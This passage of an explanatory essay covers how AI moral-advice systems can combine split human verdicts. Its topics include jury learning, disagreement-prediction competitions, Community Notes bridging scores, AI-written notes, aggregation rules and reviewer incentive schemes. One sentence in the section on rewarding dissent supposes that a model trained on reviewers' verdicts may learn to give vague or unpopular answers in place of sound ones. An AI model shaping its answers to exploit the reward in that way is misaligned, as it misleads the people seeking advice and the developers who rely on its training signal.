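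Some of that gain may have little to do with groups. A model given only the comment can't tell raters apart, so its predicted vote will tend to be unanimous. Profiles make its answers vary, which could bring the predicted vote closer to the real split even if the model assigned the dissenting votes to the wrong people. Wang and colleagues also found that profiles improved the model's estimate of the general reaction to a comment, which shouldn't depend on who is rating it.

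For moral advice, the operator could instead assign jury seats by questionnaire answers, with six for reviewers who give a parent's refusal great weight and six for those who give it little. Jury learning allows this as long as the operator has an answer from everyone in the pool.

### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of Discord, Reddit or Twitch communities to each design a twelve-person jury for an imaginary platform. The moderators saw a sample of comments and allotted seats by gender, race and politics. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries. They excluded two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", while the system would have looked for raters who described themselves as "Other".

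In the original dataset, 74% of an average comment's raters were White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people, or about nine of twelve seats, and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness. Ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked.

On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The changes fell mostly on contested comments. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46.4% of the time when the juries had changed the decision and 37.2% when the juries hadn't.

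The researchers changed the model as well as the mix of people, so the 13.6% doesn't measure the effect of the choice of jurors alone. Jury learning predicts averages more accurately than the ordinary classifier, so some decisions would probably have changed even with the dataset's original mix. The researchers could have separated the two effects by running jury learning with that mix. They also didn't ask anyone whether the new decisions were better.

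Six moderators expected their juries to rate more comments as toxic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) suggests this won't always happen. In its data, people outside the targeted group rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian people did. Likewise, giving older people more seats on a jury for the care-home answer wouldn't necessarily produce more objections, since some may think moving was the right decision for themselves or a spouse.

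### Later models of individual raters

Learning With Disagreements is a recurring competition for systems that predict how people will disagree. One task in the 2025 round was to predict each annotator's label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report results on four datasets, none of which contains moral judgments. The table compares the best system on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most common label. For irony and inference, the error reflects wrong labels. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the rating scale.

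| Task | Annotators | Best system's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reply ironic? | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| How sarcastic is this reply? | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Do these questions mean the same? | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Does this statement follow from the text? | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The improvement was largest on the last two datasets, where four annotators had each labelled hundreds of items and written explanations, which the leading systems used. On the irony dataset, which had a much larger pool of annotators, only the winning system was significantly better than the baseline. An operator with a few regular reviewers who write down their reasons, as Ruth does on her form, may therefore be able to predict their verdicts better than those of a large crowd that only gives ratings.

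The overall winner gave a language model as many of each annotator's past labels as would fit in its input. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made a negligible difference. Demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity, did improve another team's smaller model. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new reviewers.

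The second-placed team used a method much like jury learning. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models predict each annotator's label from ten examples of that person's earlier labels, then combined the predictions to estimate how the group would divide. They did not need to build a special network. All three leading systems in the competition estimated the group's division by predicting individuals first.

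Orlikowski and colleagues found further support for this approach. Giving their model each rater's identity brought its predictions closer to the real spread of ratings, particularly on the items that divided raters most, where an ordinary classifier is least useful.

The network used in jury learning has had mixed results since 2022. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of it on five datasets in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. It was often second best among the models they compared, but did much worse on the toxicity comments when they measured its errors for each demographic group. When they instead averaged the ratings of each comment, it did about as well on those comments as their own model, which sends each input to specialised sub-networks according to the rater's demographics.

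Their test may have disadvantaged jury learning on the toxicity comments. Only 40% of those raters appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets, so the network often had no training ratings from the person whose verdict it was predicting. Xu and colleagues' model did best in every demographic group on those comments, so demographics may help more when a rater's past ratings are missing. But Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics barely helped with new raters, so this is still unresolved.

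### Using predicted jurors for moral advice

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning only on toxicity, though they designed it for any task on which annotators disagree. In his doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, Gordon (2023) mentions poster design and medical treatment as other tasks on which groups may disagree irreconcilably. Moral advice seems to be another, but the predicted verdicts would have to be accurate enough to be useful.

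The evidence on moral verdicts is discouraging so far. The best model in Henderson and colleagues' study of Reddit verdicts was wrong often enough that a jury of twelve would contain three or four wrong predictions on average. The researchers advise against using models built on their data to replace feedback that people would normally give. They worry that decision-makers will wrongly assume such a model can replace talking to the population it describes.

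More accurate predictions still wouldn't make the jurors useful for finding defects. A corrected version of the care-home answer would say that someone should assess whether the mother can make this decision. The real Ruth could spot the difference between the two versions and explain it, but a model trained on her ratings might predict almost the same score for both, because both are gentle answers in favour of a move. If none of the answers she had rated contained a false claim about dementia, the model couldn't learn from her ratings that she would object to this one. If she had missed such claims before, the model would learn to predict that she'd miss them again.

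A current language model might be able to identify the false claim without Ruth's ratings. In that case, the operator should have it check the answer's facts and have a person confirm the results, because a prediction of Ruth's score wouldn't show which claim was false.

Predicted jurors also give no reasons of their own, although some of Wang and colleagues' models write an explanation before each prediction. In one example, the model predicts that a Japanese rater would find a comment offensive because of a sensitive historical subject. The explanation may help an operator understand the prediction and suggest an objection to check, but it is the model's guess about a kind of person. Someone would still have to read the answer to find out whether the objection is sound.

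For the same reason, a jury of predictions can't deliberate. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only two features of real juries: a group votes instead of one person deciding, and somebody selects the group. An operator who relies on predictions would therefore lose most of the benefit that disagreement brought in the hidden profile experiments.

Jury learning is better suited to representing people's views than to catching defects in answers. An operator could run it on every answer, which no human panel could do, to estimate how opinion would divide among people who give different weight to a parent's refusal. The operator would still need real reviewers to say what is wrong with an answer and to provide new ratings for checking the predictions.

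### Who allots the seats

In the counterfactual example, groups A and B can share twelve seats in thirteen ways. The comment passes in six and is flagged in seven. An operator who wants it to pass can give A seven seats and B five, which looks balanced. The operator can use the counterfactual tool to find the most seats B can have without changing the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator could leave out a relevant group or include a harmful one, deliberately or by mistake. They write that if the operator selects racist jurors, the model will be racist. Their main reply is that an ordinary classifier also follows some people's views more than others', but nobody chose those people or can see who they are. They claim that jury learning improves the process by making the choice explicit, but not that it guarantees fair results.

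Gordon and colleagues also propose that an organisation tell the people affected how it has allotted the seats, and publish an interactive version so that anyone can try a different jury. People could object to a jury's composition, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the removal of a juror. A community could also choose its jury together. A company might blame unpopular decisions on its jury, but Gordon and colleagues answer that the company remains responsible for whatever its classifier decides.

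A good reply to someone who prefers a majority vote is that the pool of voters also has a composition, and usually nobody has defended it. But publishing the jury's composition doesn't reveal how many other juries the operator tried first. The operator should set the composition before seeing any verdicts, or let someone with no stake in the release date set it. The rules that assign topics and the threshold for a flag should be set the same way, since changing either can reverse a decision just as easily.

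How the raters were recruited also affects the result, because the system fills each seat at random from the raters in the dataset. If six seats are reserved for older people, the verdict might depend on whether those raters were recruited through a campaign for the right to stay at home or in care homes, even though the jury's published composition would be the same.

Even an honest operator has no neutral way to allot the seats. They could match the seats to the population, give each viewpoint the same number, or favour the people the decision affects most, and each choice is defensible. Where the choice changes the verdict, the operator can report how, as in "flagged if group B has at least six of the twelve seats", which is more informative than picking one jury and reporting only "flagged".

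## Combining split verdicts without erasing the minority

An operator who has a panel's verdicts, real or predicted, must still choose a rule for combining them. Jury learning takes the median verdict of many juries, which makes the result more stable but doesn't help a minority that is outvoted on nearly every jury. Other rules give the minority more influence, and changing the rule can reverse a decision even if no reviewer changes their verdict.

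### Two answers with the same number of votes

Suppose the chatbot drafts two new answers for the son, and neither contains a defect. Answer X is that he should move his mother because her safety matters more than her refusal. Answer Y is that he should arrange daily visits from a carer and move her only if she keeps falling.

Twelve reviewers read answers X and Y. Eight hold view A, that a parent's safety can outweigh her refusal, and four hold view B, that her refusal should settle the matter. All eight A reviewers approve X, and none of the B reviewers do. Five A reviewers and three B reviewers approve Y.

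| Rule | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all votes | 8/12 = 67% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Equal weight for each group | (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50% | (62.5% + 75%) / 2 = 69% |
| Approval in the worst-off group | 0% | 62.5% |

The vote is a tie, but Y wins under both of the other rules. Those two rules can also produce different winners. Suppose all eight A reviewers and two of the four B reviewers support answer Z. Z gets 75% under equal weighting, which is more than Y, but only 50% in the worst-off group, which is less than Y. Strong support in one group can make up for weak support in another under equal weighting, but not under the worst-off rule.

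Both rules depend on how the operator defines the groups. If he splits the A reviewers into those who have looked after a parent and those who haven't, with four in each, X's score under equal weighting goes back up to 67%. Even if he has an innocent reason for the split, it counts view A twice.

Small groups also make the scores unstable. Each B reviewer accounts for 25 percentage points of the group's approval, so if one of them stops approving of Y, Y's worst-off score falls from 62.5% to 50%. The problem grows with the number of groups, because the worst-off rule uses the lowest group score, which may be low by chance. If an operator has ten groups of four, and 70% of the people in each group's population would approve an answer, at least one group will have approval of 50% or less about 99% of the time.

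### Reporting who disagreed and why

The operator can avoid some of these choices by publishing the full count of verdicts. But X and Y both received eight approvals and four rejections, so he has to break the counts down by viewpoint. For X, he could report that all eight reviewers who let safety outweigh a refusal approved it, and that all four who disagree rejected it. Readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer.

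Figures still leave out the reasons. In a written minority report, reviewers who reject the result explain why. For X, the B reviewers might write:

*The mother has refused to move, and nobody has shown that she can't understand the risk of another fall. Adults may take risks in their own homes. We would accept advice to arrange a carer and ask her again.*

The first sentence contains factual claims, so an A reviewer can check them against the son's message. The middle sentence is a moral claim that the majority can reject but shouldn't edit. The last sentence is the most useful to the operator because it describes an answer that might satisfy both groups, which he could draft and put to the panel.

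One dissenter should be enough to trigger a report. If the operator requires a minimum number, smaller minorities will again go unreported. He can keep the full text for developers and auditors and show the son a sentence or two, since few people asking a chatbot for advice want to read twelve opinions.

### Building the rules into training

If a developer sets the RLHF reward from the pooled votes, answers X and Y have the same target of 67% approval, and nothing in the training favours the one both groups can accept. Researchers began adapting two alternatives for use with language models in 2023 and 2024.

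A distributional preference model predicts the spread of scores people would give an answer. Suppose twelve reviewers score two answers from 0 to 10. Eight give the first answer a 9 and four give it a 1, for an average of 6.3. All twelve give the second answer a 6. A developer who rewards the average favours the first answer. A distributional model would let the developer reward the 25th-percentile score instead, which is 1 for the first answer and 6 for the second. The developer still has to choose the percentile, which determines how much a minority's dislike counts.

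The spread doesn't reveal who is unhappy, as X and Y show. For a worst-group objective, the developer therefore records each reviewer's group and trains the model to achieve

max over *π* of min over *g* of *R*(*g*, *π*),

where *π* is the model's way of answering and *R*(*g*, *π*) is the average approval that group *g* gives its answers. In practice, he can measure each group's approval after every round of training, then give more weight to the least satisfied group in the next round.

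This protects groups on average, but not in every answer. If the model always gives Y, the worst-off group is A, with 62.5% approval. If it gives X in one conversation out of nine and Y in the other eight, approval is 66.7% in both groups. The objective therefore scores the second model higher, even though everyone in B rejects X. A developer who wants to rule that out has to apply the worst-off rule to each answer separately.

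Ali and colleagues' results support keeping individual ratings in training, though they concern toxicity rather than moral advice. Van der Meer and colleagues found with chatbot safety ratings that helping the worst-served people can make predictions worse overall.

### Moral dilemmas that divide people

The most direct evidence on moral judgments comes from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026). Russo, Nozza and colleagues collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Henderson and colleagues used, along with 51,776 verdicts (about 32 per dilemma) on whether the writer had acted acceptably. They had a language model rewrite the posts to remove the forum's style, and kept only those that the model no longer classified as coming from the forum. This made it less likely that the models under test had memorised the answers.

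The researchers asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human verdicts, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers approve of an action, the gap is 30 percentage points. The average gap was 25 points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. A council that combined verdicts from all ten models had the smallest average gap, at 22 points.

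The models came close to people's verdicts when at least 90% of people agreed. When people divided almost evenly, the gap was about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models. Any model that always gives the majority verdict will show this pattern, missing by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 when 55% do. The result therefore shows that the models reproduce too little disagreement, which matters for predicting opinion. It doesn't show that their advice on divisive questions is worse, since an adviser may reasonably reach the same conclusion each time.

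The models' explanations also contained a narrower range of reasons than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types. Each group's ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions for the models and 35.2% for people. Autonomy made up 22.3% of mentions in the models' explanations and 5.5% in people's.

To widen the range, the researchers changed the prompt, not the model's training. They counted how often people mentioned each value, adjusted the frequencies for the dilemma's topic, and drew random profiles from the result. Each profile contains a few values with weights that add up to 1. For the son's question, one profile might be 0.5 for autonomy, 0.3 for respect and 0.2 for care, while another might put most of the weight on protection. The model judges the dilemma once with each profile, and the researchers count its verdicts.

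The average gap fell from 22 points with the council to 8. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 to 11. Varying the prompt alone doesn't seem to be enough, because profiles based on six broad moral categories, such as fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement.

On the most divisive dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5, but 5 looks too low. With 32 independent answers to an evenly split dilemma, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points, even if the model's probability of approving exactly matched the share of people who approved. The improvement may well be real, but its size on these dilemmas needs checking. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and o1, are also no longer current.

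A model that matches public opinion in this way gives different people different verdicts. If a third of the public thinks the mother should stay, about a third of the sons who ask will be told that, depending on which profile the system draws. Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into one reply that covers the range of reasonable views. In a study with 100 participants, people rated these replies as more pluralistic than ordinary ones and about as clear and useful, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons. Acknowledging the minority seems to do little harm to quality, though most users may not value it much.

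### How bridging scores an item

Bridging doesn't require the operator to define any groups. It infers from past ratings which people usually disagree, then looks for items that both sides approve. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the version that Twitter built to choose which volunteers' notes to display under misleading tweets. The system fits this equation to all the ratings at once:

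predicted rating = *μ* + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* · *f_n*

A rating is 1 if rater *u* finds note *n* helpful and 0 if she doesn't.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to reviews of moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* | How favourable ratings are in general | Reviewers approve many of the answers they read |
| *i_u* | How lenient this rater is | George, who rejects nearly everything, has a low value |
| *f_u* | The rater's position on a scale of viewpoints | Ruth and Tom are at opposite ends |
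| *f_n* | The item's position on the same scale | An answer that favours moving the mother is at Tom's end |
| *i_n* | Approval that the other terms don't explain | The item's final score |

The product of *f_u* and *f_n* raises the predicted rating when a rater and an item are on the same side, because the two factors have the same sign, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The equation therefore predicts that Tom will like answers that favour a move, and his approval of one adds little to its score. It predicts a lower rating from Ruth, so her approval of the same answer pushes *i_n* up.

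Suppose *μ* is 0.3, all twelve reviewers are equally lenient (*i_u* = 0), and the A reviewers have a viewpoint of +1 and the B reviewers −1. For X, the prediction should be 1 for A reviewers and 0 for B reviewers:

0.3 + *i_n* + *f_n* = 1
0.3 + *i_n* − *f_n* = 0

For X, the solution is *f_n* = 0.5 and *i_n* = 0.2. For Y, the predictions should match the two groups' approval rates, 0.625 and 0.75, which gives *f_n* = −0.06 and *i_n* = 0.39. Both answers got eight votes, but Y's score is almost twice as high because the viewpoint term accounts for most of the support for X.

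In this simple case, *i_n* is the approval under equal group weighting minus the baseline of 0.3. Like equal weighting, bridging can therefore rank an answer that most of one group rejects above an answer that a majority of each group approves. An answer that all A reviewers and 45% of B reviewers approve would score 0.425, while one that 70% of each group approve would score 0.40. An operator who wants to prevent this also needs the worst-off rule.

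Real data are messier because most people rate only a few notes. The system has to estimate every term together, and it does so by minimising

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 (*i_u*² + *i_n*² + *μ*²) + 0.03 (*f_u*² + *f_n*²).

The last two parts penalize large values. The penalty is five times heavier on *i_n* than on *f_n*, so the system explains a rating by viewpoint where possible.

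This matters most when only one side has rated an item. If only the eight A reviewers had rated X, the equation would fit perfectly as long as *i_n* and *f_n* added up to 0.7, and the ratings couldn't determine how to divide that total. The smallest total penalty comes from giving about 0.12 to *i_n* and 0.58 to *f_n*. With equal penalties, each would be 0.35. The heavier penalty on *i_n* therefore makes the system treat one-sided praise as mostly partisan until someone from the other side agrees.

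Twitter then classed a note as helpful if its *i_n* was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. The system also removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then refitted the equation. This can exclude sincere dissenters as well as careless raters.

Those cut-offs are from 2022. X (formerly Twitter) keeps its scoring code and user guide in a public repository, where anyone planning to copy the system can look up the current values. By 2026 the system also had a separate check that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines.

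### What bridging achieved for notes

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared bridging with the rule it replaced, which displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points.

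The researchers had used that survey to choose among several algorithms, which probably made the winning algorithm look better than it was. In a second survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, so bridging narrowed the gap between the parties but didn't close it.

These notes supply factual context, not moral verdicts. Two people who disagree about abortion can both accept a corrected statistic about it because they can check the source, but they may never agree on whether abortion is wrong. A high bridging score for a moral answer might mean that the answer is fair to both sides, or only that it is too evasive for anyone to dislike.

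Bridging also misses defects that both sides overlook. If most reviewers of the original care-home answer believed its false claim that early dementia takes away a person's right to decide, the claim would not lower the answer's score. Ruth's written objection would lower it if other reviewers read the objection before rating.

### Notes written by AI systems

X now lets AI accounts write notes, which human volunteers rate as they rate notes by people. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, examined the results for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 active AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes.

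| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Rated helpful, so displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Reached a verdict, helpful or not | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| Rated helpful, out of those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

AI notes were more than twice as likely to be displayed. They reached a verdict more often, and the verdict was more often favourable. Purnell treats the last percentage in the table, 88.8% against 68.5%, as the best measure of quality because it leaves out notes that too few people had rated. But it also leaves out notes that the system held back because their support came from one side, which are the failures that matter most to anyone interested in bridging.

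The AI and human notes cover different sets of posts. AI accounts choose which posts to write about and can write only about those they classify as misleading, whereas people also write notes saying that a post is not misleading. Still, AI notes were displayed more often within every main topic. On politics, 15.8% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 5.7% of human ones.

The raters' complaints suggest that AI notes had the advantage because they seemed less argumentative or biased. Among "not helpful" ratings, raters called AI notes argumentative or biased 21.2% of the time and human notes 33.3% of the time. They called both kinds incorrect about equally often (31.9% for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes). The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one.

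AI systems therefore seem good at finding wording that people on both sides will accept. An operator could have the chatbot write several versions of its advice and keep the one with the highest bridging score. The figures are weaker evidence that this would reduce factual errors, so the operator should check the versions for defects before scoring them. Otherwise, a neutral tone could help a version with a false claim get selected.

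### Whether agreement lasts

X keeps collecting ratings on a Community Note after displaying it, and hides the note if its score falls too low. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 displayed notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. Notes about health or politics, and those on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

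The researchers used past ratings to identify which raters usually agreed with a note's author and which usually disagreed. Once a note was displayed, it received many more ratings. Raters similar to the author became more favourable, while opposed raters became more negative. According to the researchers' simulations, the opposed raters' reaction contributed substantially to the disappearances.

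The early raters may have been unusually open-minded, in which case the first score overstated the agreement and more typical raters joined once the note was displayed. Or people may vote against a note because they want it removed, even if they think it is accurate or useful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own posts as unhelpful. The note had been rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed, and it lost that status after about a day. Reporters found at least twenty other such requests from that channel and another one. The wider study doesn't show how many of the 13,202 notes disappeared for this reason.

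An operator with a fixed panel can avoid the problem by closing the vote before publishing the result. If people object later, the operator should reopen the case when someone reports a defect or a new consideration, not merely because more people oppose the result.

Requiring agreement also limits what a system can address. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) suggests that trust in notes may depend on their avoiding controversial content, so displaying more notes could erode that trust. ISD, a non-profit that researches online harms, also found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. An operator could use bridging to choose training examples or audit past answers, but the son expects a reply in seconds and couldn't wait for volunteers to agree on each one.

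### Why a dissenter should accept the result

Suppose the operator adopts X because eight of twelve reviewers approve it. Ruth, who holds view B, can object that the count gives her no reason to accept the answer. She thinks it is wrong to override the mother's refusal, and the fact that eight people disagree doesn't answer her argument. Changing the rule only changes who can complain. If the operator gave the groups equal weight and adopted Y, the four reviewers who reject Y could make the same objection.

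The size of a majority can be evidence. If twelve people judged independently, and each had a 60% chance of being right, a split of eight to four would make the majority's answer about five times as likely to be right as the minority's. But the A reviewers aren't independent. They approve X because they share a view about safety and refusal, so their eight votes are closer to one opinion counted eight times. Ruth also has no reason to grant that people with that view are right 60% of the time, because she disputes whether they are right.

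The best reply is that a fair procedure can give someone a reason to go along with a decision she still believes is mistaken. People accept the election of candidates they voted against because the country needs one government, everyone had an equal vote, and they can try again next time. An operator also has to choose a default behaviour for his chatbot. If he refuses to combine people's verdicts, the default will come from his own opinion or the accidents of training, which Ruth has even less reason to accept.

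For this reply to work, he has to choose the rule before he knows which answer it favours, and he should be able to defend it to members of both groups. Someone who didn't know whether she would hold view A or view B would have a 67% chance of approving X and the same chance of approving Y. But whether she approved X would depend entirely on her group. If she wanted to avoid belonging to a group whose members all reject the answer, she would choose a rule that favours Y. An A reviewer could accept that argument without giving up his view about the mother, or reject it if he thinks only the total number of satisfied people matters.

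The reply also applies only to cases that need a common decision. The operator may need one policy on whether his chatbot will help a user deceive a relative, but he doesn't need one verdict on whether every son should move his mother. The chatbot can give this son the facts about dementia and assessment, explain the reasons on each side, and leave the decision to the family. Ruth could accept that more easily than X, since it doesn't tell anyone to override a refusal.

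The comparison with elections is weakest when the same group is always in the minority. Voters who lose can hope to win next time, but if reviewers split into the same groups of eight and four on a hundred questions, the four who hold view B lose every majority vote. An operator can check for this by counting how often each group's preferred answer wins over a year. If one group almost never wins, the operator can't reassure its members that they will win later.

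## How rewarding dissent goes wrong

Objecting to an answer takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to quote a passage and explain what is wrong. An operator might therefore reward objections. But reviewers may then invent them, and partisans may use them to block answers they dislike. If the operator also trains a model on the verdicts, the model may learn to give vague or unpopular answers instead of sound ones.

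### Reviewers who invent objections

Suppose the operator corrects the care-home answer so that it tells the son to have someone assess whether his mother can decide where to live. The operator then sends the new version to Ruth and offers her $2 for every defect she reports. She finds none, but she could write that the answer ignores the mother's neighbours, or that it never defines "safety". Both statements are true, so she can collect the money without lying.

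Suppose 5 of 100 answers have a defect. Without the bonus, Ruth reports 4 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so 29% of her objections are correct. With the bonus, she objects to all 100 answers. She now catches all 5 defects, but only 5% of her objections are correct, and the operator learns nothing from the fact that she objected.

### Why contests reward exaggeration

Ranking reviewers against each other creates another problem, which researchers have studied in forecasting. Suppose the operator asks Ruth and Tom how likely a specialist is to uphold a certain objection. Ruth believes the chance is 80% and Tom believes it is 90%. The operator scores each forecast as

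1 − (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the specialist upholds the objection and 0 if she dismisses it. If he pays reviewers in proportion to their scores, each earns the most on average by reporting what she believes. If he gives a single prize for the higher score, honesty no longer pays. The table assumes that Tom reports 90%.

| Ruth's forecast | Score if upheld | Score if dismissed | Her expected score | Her chance of beating Tom |
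|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.998 | 0.098 | 0.82 | 80% |

The two beliefs come from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). Exaggerating makes Ruth's forecast slightly worse but quadruples her chance of winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate, moving her report towards 0% or 100%.

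Ruth exaggerates, but she still forecasts the outcome she thinks more likely. A contrarian forecasts the less likely one, which can pay when reviewers share a prize. Suppose ten reviewers each think an answer is 80% likely to be sound, and those whose verdict matches the specialist's split $100. If all ten say "sound", each can expect $8. If Ruth alone says "defective", she can expect $20, because she would win the whole prize in the 20% of cases where she is right. A second dissenter can still expect $10, but a third would do better to stay with the majority. The operator therefore gets two reports of a defect in an answer that all ten reviewers think is probably sound.

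Real contestants think this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

One solution is to pay each forecaster her own score minus the average of the others' scores, as Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Ruth can't change the others' scores, so she has no reason to exaggerate. But this requires paying everyone. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with only one prize can't always make honesty the single best strategy unless it involves chance. They suggest a lottery in which a better score improves the odds of winning. With two forecasters, Ruth's chance would be 50% plus half the difference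 between her score and Tom's. She would expect to win 50.5% of the time with an honest forecast and 49.4% with the exaggerated one.

The lottery removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the better forecaster wins a single lottery only slightly more often than the worse one. If the operator runs a separate lottery for each of many unrelated questions and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, the best forecaster is almost certain to get it.

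Exaggeration may do little harm if the operator only wants an average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, under one common model, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts can use honest reports. An operator who reads Ruth's form to decide whether to check her objection also needs to know how sure she really is.

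### The Bayesian truth serum

These scoring methods need an outcome. A specialist can rule on the claim about dementia, but nobody will ever announce whether it was wrong to move the mother. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers to questions like this, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. She earns points for an accurate prediction, and her own answer earns

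log (actual share giving that answer / average predicted share).

Suppose reviewers predict that 20% of them will call the move wrong, and 30% do. Each reviewer who called it wrong earns log(30/20), or 0.41 points, and each of the others gets log(70/80), or −0.13. The method rewards answers that are more common than reviewers predicted, so an unpopular answer earns nothing if they predicted its share correctly.

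The method encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Ruth thinks the move is wrong, so she estimates that 30% of reviewers agree with her. Reviewers who disagree with her make lower estimates. She therefore expects her real opinion to be more common than reviewers predict on average, and expects to earn more by stating it.

This works only if reviewers start with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide, and their estimates differ only because each reviewer took their own opinion as a clue. There must also be enough reviewers that one answer hardly changes the shares, and Ruth must expect the others to answer honestly too.

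Opposed reviewers are unlikely to start with the same beliefs about public opinion. Suppose Ruth has campaigned on this issue for years, mostly without success, and thinks only 10% of reviewers agree with her. She expects the others to predict 20%. By her own estimate, an honest answer would earn −0.69 points and saying that the move is not wrong would earn 0.12, so the truth serum would reward her for hiding her dissent.

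A panel of twelve is also too small, since each reviewer accounts for 8% of the result. A campaign group could have its members give the same answer and predict that few people would give it.

A related method uses the same kind of surprise to find correct answers. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to say so. People who know better also expect many others to make this mistake. The correct answer is therefore more common than people predict. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, says that this method could apply to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion.

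It might well work for the claim about dementia, because reviewers who know the claim is false probably also know that many people believe it. It is much less convincing for the moral verdict. If more reviewers than expected call the move wrong, they may have noticed something the others missed, or everyone may have underestimated how common that view is.

### Partisans who object to one side

Some reviewers will object even without a reward. Suppose the operator holds back every answer that has an unresolved objection, and a group that campaigns for old people's right to stay at home finds out. Its members can then block every answer that favours moving an old person out of their home until somebody has checked their objections.

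The campaigners can also do damage with accurate objections. Suppose 100 answers favour moving a parent and 100 favour leaving the parent at home, and ten answers on each side have a defect. They report eight of the defects in answers that favour a move and none in the others. All eight reports are correct, but once the operator fixes those answers, two defective answers remain in favour of a move and ten in favour of staying. The operator's records also make the answers that favour a move look much less reliable, although both sides started with the same number of defects.

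The evidence on partisans is more encouraging than this example suggests. In Martel and colleagues' survey, 77% of the flags from the more politically motivated half of participants were on false headlines, compared with 61.5% from the less motivated half. Excluding the more motivated half would have removed two-thirds of all flags. Birdwatch was also short of active volunteers, as 74% of the people Twitter accepted never wrote a note.

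Martel and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling and a wish to be accurate can work together, since people have both reasons to object to a false statement from the other side. But participants couldn't remove a headline or tweet by flagging it, so they had less to gain from a groundless flag than a campaigner who can block an answer. More extreme Birdwatch volunteers aimed a larger share of their flags at the other side. An operator can use such people if he recruits them from both sides and chooses which answers they review.

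### Paying for correct objections

The operator could pay only when both members of a mixed pair of adjudicators uphold an objection. Under the error rates assumed earlier, such a pair upholds about 67% of objections to real defects and 4% of groundless ones. If each upheld objection earns $10, a groundless one earns only 40 cents on average, but a reviewer who can write 30 of them in an hour would make about $12.

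He could also charge reviewers $5 whenever both adjudicators dismiss an objection. They dismiss 54% of groundless claims, so inventing one would lose $2.30 on average. But Ruth would then have no financial reason to report a possible defect unless she thought it was at least 26% likely to be real. If she saw a one-in-five chance that the answer contained a dangerous mistake, the operator would probably want to know, but she would lose money on average by telling him.

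Reviewers would also learn what adjudicators tend to accept. If adjudicators usually uphold reports of false facts and dismiss reports of omissions, Ruth will stop reporting omissions, including important ones.

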